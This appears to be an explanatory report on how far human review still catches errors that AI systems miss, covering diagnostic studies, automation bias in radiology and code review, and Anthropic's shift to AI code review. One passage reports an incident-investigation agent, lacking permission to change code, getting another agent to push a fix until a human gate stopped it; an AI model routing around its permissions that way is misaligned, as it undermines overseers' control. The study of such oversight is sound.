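The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. As many as 7 senior and 13 intermediate physicians could have been right about a case that the table lists under "nobody". The model was also wrong in only four cases, and a reviewer with a 30% chance of catching each error would miss all four about a quarter of the time.

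The choice of cases also favoured the model. Li and colleagues deliberately selected diseases that orthopaedic physicians rarely see, and a language model should do best on tasks that need broad recall of the medical literature. The physicians had no scans and could not consult references. The model's training data may have included the disease catalogue or similar descriptions. The study is good evidence that a specialist working from memory adds little to a strong model on rare diseases, but it is much weaker evidence about specialists doing ordinary work.

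Afterwards the physicians read the model's main diagnosis and five alternatives, then diagnosed the same cases again. The senior physicians' average rose to 83% and the intermediate physicians' to 69%, both still below the model's 90%. In one case, however, the model's main diagnosis was wrong and most of the senior physicians gave the right one, asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, which was among the model's alternatives. Most of them hadn't named it before seeing the list.

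### Whether better models leave people less to catch

A more accurate model leaves people fewer errors to catch. They might also catch a smaller share of those errors, if the ones that disappear first are the ones people find easy to catch too.

In the study by Zöller and colleagues, which tested every model on the same cases, the best model missed fewer diagnoses than the weakest, and a physician caught a smaller share of those misses. The weakest model missed 54% of the diagnoses, and a physician caught 38% of those, or about 21% of all cases. The best model missed 34%, and a physician caught 30% of those, or about 10% of all cases. The error correlation was roughly 0.3 for both models.

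That pattern may not hold for today's models. If a model missed only 10% of diagnoses and the correlation stayed at 0.3, the same physician would catch about 6% of its misses. If the correlation fell to 0.1, the physician would catch about 36%.

Two studies have more recent figures for people without specialist training. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with majority votes of paid online participants on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. Shi and colleagues compared their committees with Claude Sonnet on tasks closer to AI oversight, such as judging whether an agent's plan was safe.

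| Study | People | Model | Model's error rate | Share of its errors that people got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zöller and colleagues | One physician | Weakest of five | 54% | 38% |
| Zöller and colleagues | One physician | Best of five | 34% | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Majority of untrained people | GPT-5-mini | 31% | about 29% |
| Shi and colleagues | Three untrained people | Claude Sonnet | 35% | 37% |
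| Li and colleagues | Majority of a group of specialists | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0 of 4 cases |

The similar percentages in the first four rows don't show that people reliably catch a third of what AI misses. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because combining answers gains little when one source is nearly perfect. This excludes tasks on which AI rarely fails. Only one row has a model as accurate as 90%, and its percentage is based on four errors.

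Guessing also inflates some of the figures. If a question has two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", a coin toss will be right on about half of the items the model gets wrong. In open-ended diagnosis a guess is almost never right, so the 30% to 38% that Zöller and colleagues found is much better evidence that the physicians had knowledge the models lacked.

Theory gives a reason to expect the benefit of human-AI teamwork to run out as AI improves, at least when a person makes the final decision with the AI's advice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the advice helps more than it misleads only once the AI reaches a certain ability, and above a higher level the AI does better alone. The two together outperform either alone only between those levels, a range that narrows as their information overlaps more.

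### Reviews of code, instructions and papers

Diagnosing a patient differs from reviewing someone else's work because a reviewer has to notice problems that no one has asked about. Studies of what human and AI reviewers notice find large differences, but their design doesn't let us calculate how often people catch errors that AI misses.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* collected 1,962 validated concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to instruction files for coding agents. Codex running GPT-5.5, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model then reviewed the same changes with access to the whole program. They raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human concerns.

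AI reviewers commented more on structure, while people commented more on missing or false content and on whether a rule was needed at all. For example, an instruction file might tell an agent to use a version of a programming language that doesn't exist yet. The file would still be well-formed English, and no compiler would reject it.

This benchmark contains only concerns that people raised, so it can't show how many real problems people overlooked. It also doesn't test how many of one reviewer's concerns a second reviewer would raise. That number might be low too, because reviewers choose a few of the many points they could make.

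Kim and colleagues found that, for scientific papers, an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human review, while another human reviewer raised 25.8%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in any human review. Because two people overlap about as little as a person and an AI system do, a low overlap between a person's comments and an AI system's is weak evidence of a specifically human ability. It may only mean that a paper has more faults than any single reviewer will list.

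AI and human reviewers also make different kinds of comments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI comments concentrated on defects and code improvements, while human comments covered a wider range. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of research papers raised many specific technical problems, while people raised more high-level ones. That fits the idea that people know more about what the work is for. But not every comment identifies an error, so counting comments by type doesn't show how many serious errors would have been missed without a human reviewer.

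People can catch errors only in work they review. In about 72% of the 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files, no reviewer, human or AI, made a substantive comment on the instructions. Most of the changes also altered other files, which divided reviewers' attention.

### Whether the pair beats the better one alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, they expressed every difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

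On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone in cases where people were better than the AI system, but where the AI system was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI system's alone.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found similar results with generative AI. People using it did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of 54 experiments that also tested the AI system alone, people using AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The drop from −0.23 in the earlier experiments to −0.35 is too uncertain to show that teamwork is getting worse, and the later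 figure is −0.20 without eight unusual experiments.

AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results for the 2026 meta-analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company audited further samples, so the meta-analysis itself relied on AI work with limited human review.

A medical trial shows how large the loss can be. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six difficult cases with or without GPT-4. All of them could use their normal reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

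The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the physicians never saw those answers. They had to question the model themselves, whereas the researchers had carefully developed the prompt for the model-only test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, points out that nobody tested the explanations offered for the result, such as poor prompting or physicians dismissing correct suggestions. The trial used only six cases and a model that is now far out of date, so it is best read as showing that people don't necessarily make better decisions when they have access to a model that outperforms them.

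These results are evidence against giving a person the AI's answer and letting them make the final decision, as more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis did. They are weaker evidence against other arrangements. Dividing the work so that people and AI handle different parts was associated with better results in the 2026 analysis, although that comparison was exploratory. Zöller and colleagues got their gains by keeping the judgements separate and then combining them with a formula.

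### Knowing whom to believe

When people and AI make different errors, combining their judgments helps only if someone can tell which is right in each case. In one set of experiments covered by the 2024 meta-analysis, participants did two tasks with an AI system that was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This would explain both results, but it remains a hypothesis.

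The problem gets harder as the AI system improves, even if people's errors stay unrelated to its own. Suppose a person and an AI system each judge whether 1,000 code changes are sound, and the person is wrong about 100.

| AI's wrong verdicts | Disagreements | Person is right | AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 108 | 9 | 99 |

The person corrects 90% of the AI's errors in both rows, but in the second row the person is right in only one in twelve disagreements. A manager who knows only which of the two is more accurate overall should side with the AI every time, and would therefore reject the person's nine correct objections.

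To do better, the manager needs some clue about which objections are right. Both studies of untrained people tried using confidence. Xu and colleagues tested rules that replaced the model's answer with the human's when the model's confidence seemed low. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to about 78%. The best one reached 69.3%, a gain so small that the study had almost no chance of distinguishing it from luck. The rules kept the model's answer on at least 93% of the questions.

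Shi and colleagues tested rules of this kind in 260 set-ups. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. On average, even the best rule in each set-up did 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source alone. Confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough for the rules to improve accuracy on average. When one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers were picked at random, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 64% for the human committees, whose confidence was measured by their level of agreement.

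Xu and colleagues found that people and GPT-5-mini noticed different things in some deception tasks. People picked up on social manipulation and on warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. People had the most to add on the deception tasks, but the model's confidence was least useful there. It was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so it could not reliably show when to ask a person for a second opinion.

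People corrected fewer of the model's errors when they could see its suggestions. In the study by Shi and colleagues, committees working alone were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%, because their errors had become more like the model's. Their overall accuracy barely changed, so a company that tracked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the drop in corrections.

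Code review has an advantage over these tasks because people can often settle a disagreement by investigating it. If a reviewer says that the program will text a reset code to a number changed yesterday, an engineer can change a number, request a code and see where it goes. The engineer doesn't need to know beforehand whether the reviewer or the AI checker is more reliable. In the study by Shi and colleagues, exactly one of the two sources was right on about 282 of every 1,000 items, and on 127 of those it was the committee. Someone who could settle all 282 would have achieved the full gain to 78.0%.

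Settling disagreements takes time, though. In the example with 1,000 code changes, an engineer would have to look into two disagreements for each AI error found if the AI is wrong about 100 changes, and twelve if it is wrong about 10. Looking into twelve may be well worth the time if a quick test can settle each one and the error is a serious bug. It is harder to justify when the disagreements are about whether a design will be hard to maintain, because no test can settle them and the engineer must again decide whom to believe.

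## Whether reviewers stay independent once they see the AI's verdict

A reviewer who would have caught an error alone may miss it after reading that an AI checker found nothing wrong. The committees that Shi and colleagues studied corrected far fewer of the model's errors once they had seen its suggestions. Reviewers influenced in this way become more likely to miss the same errors as the checker, so more errors get past both.

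Seeing the AI's verdict can make reviewers less independent in several ways. They may anchor on its answer, starting from it and adjusting too little, or search less once it reports no errors. Over months, they can become less vigilant because the AI is nearly always right, and they can lose the skill to find errors unaided.

### Automation bias and complacency

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related problems. Complacency is a failure to keep watch over the machine, and it appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning.

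Complacency and automation bias overlap, but they need different remedies. A code reviewer with a long queue who approves a change without opening the file is complacent. A reviewer who reads the password-reset code but drops a worry about recently changed phone numbers because the AI checker passed the change shows automation bias. Hiding the AI's verdict may help the reviewer who dropped a good objection, but it does nothing for one who never opened the file.

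Ghanem cites the same review as finding that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. If so, making overseers aware of it, as Article 14 requires, is unlikely to be enough.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was an AI system's. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

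| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

In this experiment, the very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accounts often say that accuracy "fell" from the first figure to the second, which sounds like a before-and-after measurement, but the published comparison has no unaided readings. Right suggestions presumably raised some scores and wrong ones lowered others, so the 37-point gap combines the two effects. If these radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their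 own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 points, but if they would have rated only 55% correctly, the drop was about 10 points.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The typical reader caught 71% of those cancers when reading alone, but only 39% with the tool. Seeing the AI's output therefore cut the catch rate for cancers the tool missed by almost half.

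Some of that drop may have another cause. The tool also wrongly marked 14 cases that weren't cancer, but readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, up from 21% without it. So they may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, whatever the tool showed. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of reading the cases again.

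Judging by eye tracking, the readers searched only slightly less when they had the AI tool. On the cancers that the AI missed, they fixated on 0.44 points per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, says that the eye-tracking data explain the mechanism. That seems too strong, since the 6% drop in fixations is small compared with the 32-point drop in detection.

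A narrower search can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Focusing on the areas the AI marks saves effort when it marks the right ones, but does harm when the cancer is elsewhere.

Experience may protect some reviewers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the rate was 63% both with and without AI. However, each group contributed only 30 such readings, and reviewers who resist a false alarm may not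 catch an aneurysm that the AI missed.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader made the final decision after either a radiologist or an AI had read the case. On the first reading, the radiologists missed 15.7% of the cancers and the AI missed 16.4%. After the second reading, 9.3% of the cancers were still missed when a radiologist had read first, compared with 14.8% when the AI had. The second readers may have deferred more to the AI than to the radiologists, or the cancers the AI missed may have been harder to see.

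### Code, court files and research papers

Programmers also tend to focus on the parts of the code that an AI has flagged. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 flaws in small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. The developers did some reviews from scratch, started some from a GPT-4 review, and started others from a review that listed every planted flaw.

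Developers who were given GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the places it had pointed out. They found more minor issues than developers working alone, but did not find more high-severity ones. They also saved no time, even with the complete list of issues, because they had to check each comment against the code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes this as counterproductive, but the results don't show that they found fewer high-severity issues. The longest program had only 528 lines, so a narrow search might miss more in a large change.

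Knowing that an AI wrote the code can also change a review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) looked for different things when the code was labeled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and concentrated on quality and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Reviewers' trust in AI can therefore determine which kind of error they look for, before any AI checker has given a verdict.

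An experiment in law had a better result. American courts often grant a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff, when the person sued doesn't respond. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks debt cases against seven legal requirements and cites the passages behind each recommendation. Law students who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students without it. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier work suggests that people rely less on wrong advice when they can check the evidence than when they read an account of the AI's reasoning.

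Checking the evidence takes effort, and some people have another AI do it. When Kim and colleagues had scientists rate AI reviews of research papers, one scientist reported using Claude Code to check whether a criticism was valid. Another thought a criticism seemed correct but hadn't read all the code. A company could record both as human review, even though an AI did the checking in one case.

### Loss of skill

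Ghanem cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed four decades ago that the more reliable a machine is, the less often people have to take over, and the less practised they are when they do.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite studies suggesting that AI assistance can reduce people's opportunities to develop expertise and critical thinking, and others suggesting that it can support learning. Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers won't restore any skill they have lost.

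### Writing findings before reading the verdict

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and calls this the cheapest protection. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two similar ones. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

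Some participants saw no suggestions, and some saw them immediately with an explanation. Others used designs meant to make them think first. Some of these participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. The last column below applies the formula for joint misses to the results.

| Design | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Error correlation with the AI |
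|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about −0.1 |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | about 0.6 |
| Designs that made people think first | 57% | 27% | about 0.35 |

People working alone were right on about half of the questions that the AI got wrong. They lost most of that advantage when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and making them think first restored a little under half of the loss. Average accuracy rose even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors, so the law students' higher accuracy doesn't show that they would have caught the assistant's mistakes.

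The designs that made participants think first seemed more complex to them, and overall accuracy was no better than when they saw the suggestion immediately. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy demanding mental work, and those people also liked the designs less. Programmers may also resist having to wait for the AI's verdict. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred having the AI's review up front to asking for help when they wanted it.

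Other changes to the display may help less. According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested showing how probable each AI output is. Buçinca and colleagues tried something similar. They showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and people did no better than with an explanation alone.

The three designs that made people think first didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. But the AI couldn't influence participants who answered first until they revised their answers. A company can therefore preserve a reviewer's independent judgment by recording what they find before seeing the AI's verdict and having someone investigate each finding, even if the reviewer later doubts it.

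Suppose two people review the password-reset change, which the AI checker has passed. One reads "no issues found" first, checks that the message goes out and the reset code expires on time, then approves the change. The other reads the request and the source code first, and writes, "What if someone changed the phone number yesterday?" This reviewer sees the AI's verdict only after the question is on record, and an engineer tests that case.

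If code reviewers behaved like the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues, those who wrote their findings before seeing the AI's verdict would catch about 36 of 50 flaws that the AI checker missed. Those who read the verdict first would catch about 20. Those rates come from ten readers and a deliberately difficult set of mammograms, so they illustrate the effect but don't predict its size in code review.

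### Planted errors, fewer items and more time

Hiding the verdict doesn't work if reviewers can guess it. If the maker fixes everything the AI checker flags before a person sees the change, the reviewer knows the AI has passed it. Planting errors among the changes gives reviewers a reason to doubt that each one is sound, and can also help measure how well they review.

Planted errors also make flaws less rare. In the earlier cost example, a reviewer reading 32 changes a day met a real flaw about once every 12 working days if the AI missed 5% of flaws. Planting one flaw for every 50 real changes would give the reviewer a planted flaw to find about every day and a half and add 2% to the reading. The company would have to keep the planted flaws from reaching customers.

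The evidence that planting errors keeps reviewers alert is indirect. Ghanem reports that experts regained their vigilance when a machine's reliability varied. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation and false feedback about people's error rates both reduced their tendency to miss rare targets. Planted errors would allow honest feedback, but reviewers might learn to spot only the kinds of flaw that the company plants.

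People can also miss planted errors without an AI to mislead them, and their independence helps little if they rarely catch errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted.

Giving reviewers fewer, better-chosen items should reduce complacency, since a heavy load encourages it. Ghanem warns that adding human involvement everywhere would make complacency worse. But flaws would still be rare among the selected items. If a tenth of the changes contain half of the AI's misses, and the AI misses 0.5% of flaws, a reviewer who reads only those changes would encounter a flaw in about one in 760, instead of one in 3,800. Telling the reviewer exactly where to look could also narrow the search, as it did for the developers in Tufano's experiment.

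Reviewers need enough time to read what they approve. In the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied, attorneys spent an average of four minutes verifying more than a dozen requirements in each case, and a case file averaged about 55 pages. When the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused, though the audit doesn't prove that haste caused the errors. The research assistants who did the audit took 14.1 minutes a case. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 cases a year would take about 7,050 hours instead of 2,000.

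### Regular work without the AI

People can also keep their skills and attention by sometimes doing the whole task themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that occasionally returning control to the operator can prevent complacency, and its computer model of human performance reproduces the effect. The paper is about people monitoring machines, so it is weaker evidence that practice preserves code review skills.

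While reviewers practice unaided, they don't have the AI to catch their mistakes. In medicine, a missed cancer could harm a patient. A software company can avoid most of the risk by running the AI checker after the person has finished, which takes longer but keeps the second check.

### Independence as a result of procedure

How a company organises review largely determines whether reviewers stay independent once they see the AI's verdict. Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned people to different designs. The correlation between people's errors and the AI's was about 0.6 when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, about 0.35 when the design made them think first, and slightly negative when they never saw a suggestion. Reviewers' own backgrounds also matter. A radiologist's training or a programmer's memory of last month's fraud case determines which errors they could catch, and some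 experts seem to resist wrong advice better than others. But because the procedure affects how much they use that ability, a company can't assume that reviewers are independent just because they are human.

AI checkers also need protection from earlier verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. Withholding an earlier verdict is easier with an AI than with a person, though, because a company can start a new session that doesn't contain it.

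Reviewers can look at a verdict they aren't supposed to see, or ask another AI for one. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were forbidden to use language models at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 said they had used one anyway. Many blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. A rule that reviewers must judge first is therefore more likely to work if the review software withholds the AI's verdict until they have submitted their findings, and if they have enough time to do the review themselves.

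## What software companies report as they cut human review

Reviewers need time to record their findings before they see the AI's verdict, and several software companies want their engineers to spend less time on review. StrongDM has gone furthest by forbidding human review of code, but Anthropic has published more figures. Anthropic's models write most of its code and also review it. The company sells both the coding agent and the AI checkers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

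### More comments, with people still approving

By March 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing about three times as much code as a year earlier, and review had become a bottleneck. Customers said their own developers were skimming many changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's response, a system in which several AI agents search a change for bugs, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes.

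The share of changes that received a substantive review comment rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced this AI review system. The AI could not approve changes, so a person still made that decision.

The increase suggests that people had been writing little about most changes, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed, since a sound change needs no comment and a substantive comment may not be about an error. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect. If they marked them carefully, the system raised few false alarms, but it could still have missed many errors.

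In one case, an engineer changed a single line of a live service, the kind of edit that normally gets quick approval. The AI checker warned that the change would stop the service from authenticating users. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. This is an example of AI catching an error that a person would have missed, so it isn't evidence that human review still catches errors AI misses.

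The AI checker's reviews cost customers $15 to $25 on average, compared with $25 for a 15-minute review by a person paid $100 an hour. At that price, the argument for the AI checker was that it read more thoroughly than a hurried person.

### Deciding which changes need a person

*Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, June 2026) described how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, divided the work between Claude and people. Claude handled style, tests and ordinary bugs. People reviewed changes that needed particular expertise, with security specialists examining sensitive code and lawyers advising on legal risk. Product managers and designers judged whether a feature was right for its users. Fung, who directs the team's engineering, expects this division to change as models improve.

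A month later, Willison (2026) published *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. They said that a designated "code owner" still reviewed every change to the most critical parts of the product, but that the AI checker increasingly did the whole review for changes to the "outer layers".

Wu said this took more than six months. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then stopped requiring human review for files where it judged that the AI checker was "catching 100% of the issues". After an incident, the team adjusts the AI checker to catch the changes that caused it and adds those changes to a permanent set of tests.

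If people looked carefully at the files that AI also reviewed and found nothing it had missed, that would be good evidence that they were adding little on those files. But Wu gives no counts, and a perfect record on a few known errors is weak evidence. A checker that misses 10% of errors still has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. Once people stop reviewing a file, they also stop finding errors that would show the decision to stop was wrong.

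The number of changes rose quickly over the same period. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main shared codebase in May, and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure may describe the busiest day rather than a typical one, because *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a company chart that shows daily merges reaching about 17,000 in early September and peaking at 30,401 on 9 September.

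At 15 minutes per change, reading 2,500 changes a day would take about 78 full-time reviewers, and reading 30,000 would take about 940. Even if reviewers caught many errors that the AI missed, Anthropic would have had trouble finding enough people to read every change.

### How the Claude Code team checks a change

The Claude Code team keeps its code separately from the main codebase, but it faces a similar increase, and Claude writes about 90% of its code. In October, Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with two colleagues, set out the team's process:

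1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program before anyone formally proposes the change. A second agent reviews the change in a new session.
2. Fixed-rule tools check style and types and run tests on several kinds of computer. Any failure blocks the change.
3. AI agents search for bugs and other agents vote on each finding. A separate AI review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the change.
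4. A classifier estimates how risky the change is and decides whether no one, one person or two people must approve it.
5. The checks run again on the latest version of the program with the change included.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do, and the team releases it gradually. Engineers can switch off a faulty feature or undo the change.

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long changes wait for them. It tries to reduce this human involvement without increasing reverts, which undo changes after they have merged, or incidents, which are failures serious enough to need an urgent response.

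Some changes need human review whatever the classifier decides. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that control its automated tests. This fixed list gives some protection against blind spots that the classifier shares with the AI checkers. For example, a password-reset change might text the reset code to the latest phone number on file. If neither the checkers nor the classifier detects the danger, the checkers will pass the change and the classifier may label it routine. A rule requiring human approval for every change to login code would still send it to a reviewer.

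Letting the author be that reviewer weakens the check. An engineer who forgot about recently changed phone numbers when asking for the feature could easily forget again when approving it. The author may notice that Claude misunderstood the request but is less likely to notice what the request left out.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes other human checks across the company in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. People review a sample of the changes that AI has approved, weighted toward the risky ones. New AI checkers begin on probation, with a person approving their comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. The sample could show which errors AI approval lets through, but Clinton doesn't report what reviewers have found in it.

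Clinton does describe one problem that human review caught. After a model upgrade, an agent that investigated incidents but had no permission to change code asked another Claude agent, which had that permission, to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the attempt, which the agents' instructions had not prevented, though the problem was an agent exceeding its role rather than a bug in the code. Clinton concluded that companies should restrict what agents can access instead of relying on instructions.

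AI review has also caused problems. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the team now stops the AI checker after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider the change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team found a reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predated the change. InfoQ highlights the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase. That would worry Horthy, whose company struggled to repair code that nobody had read for months.

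In November, Anthropic began offering customers much the same arrangement, eight months after it had described approval as a human decision. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains how one command can have Claude propose a change, review it, fix the problems it considers valid and then respond to comments for up to a week. A separate approvals agent, still in a test version, can approve changes if a customer's policy allows it. The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, warns that some settings let a change written by an AI agent merge without a person looking at it. Under one type of rule, Claude can approve a change that no AI checker has reviewed, unless the customer makes approval depend on a review.

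### Reviewers that are all Claude

Claude writes the code, searches it for bugs and votes on the findings. Paddo, a developer who otherwise admires the process, objects that "if Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it". Clinton takes nearly the opposite view, that agents "do not share biases and blindspots" when each has a narrow task and its own context.

Clinton's claim is too strong. An agent told to look only for security problems will notice things a general reviewer skips, and one agent can catch another's careless mistake. But a new session made no significant difference in Song's test, and new prompts made almost none in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment.

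Paddo's own records support using a different company's model. From 20 September to 27 October 2026, models such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of those reviews they found at least one bug that Claude, on checking, agreed was real, and in 29 they found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service failed to respond in time. Another let one user read another user's files.

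These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The 29 reviews cover only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of them. Some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and Claude was running at medium effort. Claude also decided which findings were real and rejected about a quarter of them. The same weakness that made it miss a bug could also have made it reject a correct report of that bug.

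Even if the figures are about right, they are evidence for review by a second AI model, not by a person. In most of paddo's projects, paddo was the only person who could have reviewed the changes.

### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

Clinton reports that the automated checks Anthropic now uses would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. Clinton's report seems to be the original source of this figure, which others have repeated as evidence about AI review. Clinton doesn't say how many incidents there were or how Anthropic worked out what the checks would have caught.

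All of those bugs had escaped the checks in use at the time. If people approved the changes, as was normal then, they missed the bugs too. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that AI checkers would catch some bugs missed by the kind of human review Anthropic used to have. That review may have been easy to improve on, since it produced a substantive comment on only 16% of changes.

An analysis of past incidents includes only bugs that got past human reviewers, so it doesn't measure how many of the AI checker's misses people would catch. Suppose 1,000 bugs entered the code, people caught 700 of them, and the other 300 caused incidents. Suppose also that the new AI checker would have caught 100 of those 300. Whether it could replace human review depends on how many of the 700 it would also catch.

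| Share of the 700 that the AI would also catch | Escapes with people only | Escapes with AI only | Escapes with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 235 | 200 |
| 80% | 300 | 340 | 200 |

Replacing people with AI reduces escapes from 300 to 235 in the top row but increases them to 340 in the bottom row. Both rows fit Clinton's result equally well. In either case, using human and AI review together gives the fewest escapes, provided people don't become less careful when AI also reviews the code.

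The other two-thirds of the bugs would also have got past the new automated checks. Clinton's figure doesn't show whether a careful specialist would have caught some of them or whether they were too hard for anyone to see by reading the code.

The one-third figure could also be too high for new bugs. Wu says the Claude Code team adjusts its AI checker to catch the code changes that caused past incidents. If Anthropic had already done this for the bugs Clinton counted, the checker would have had an advantage on them that it won't have on new bugs.

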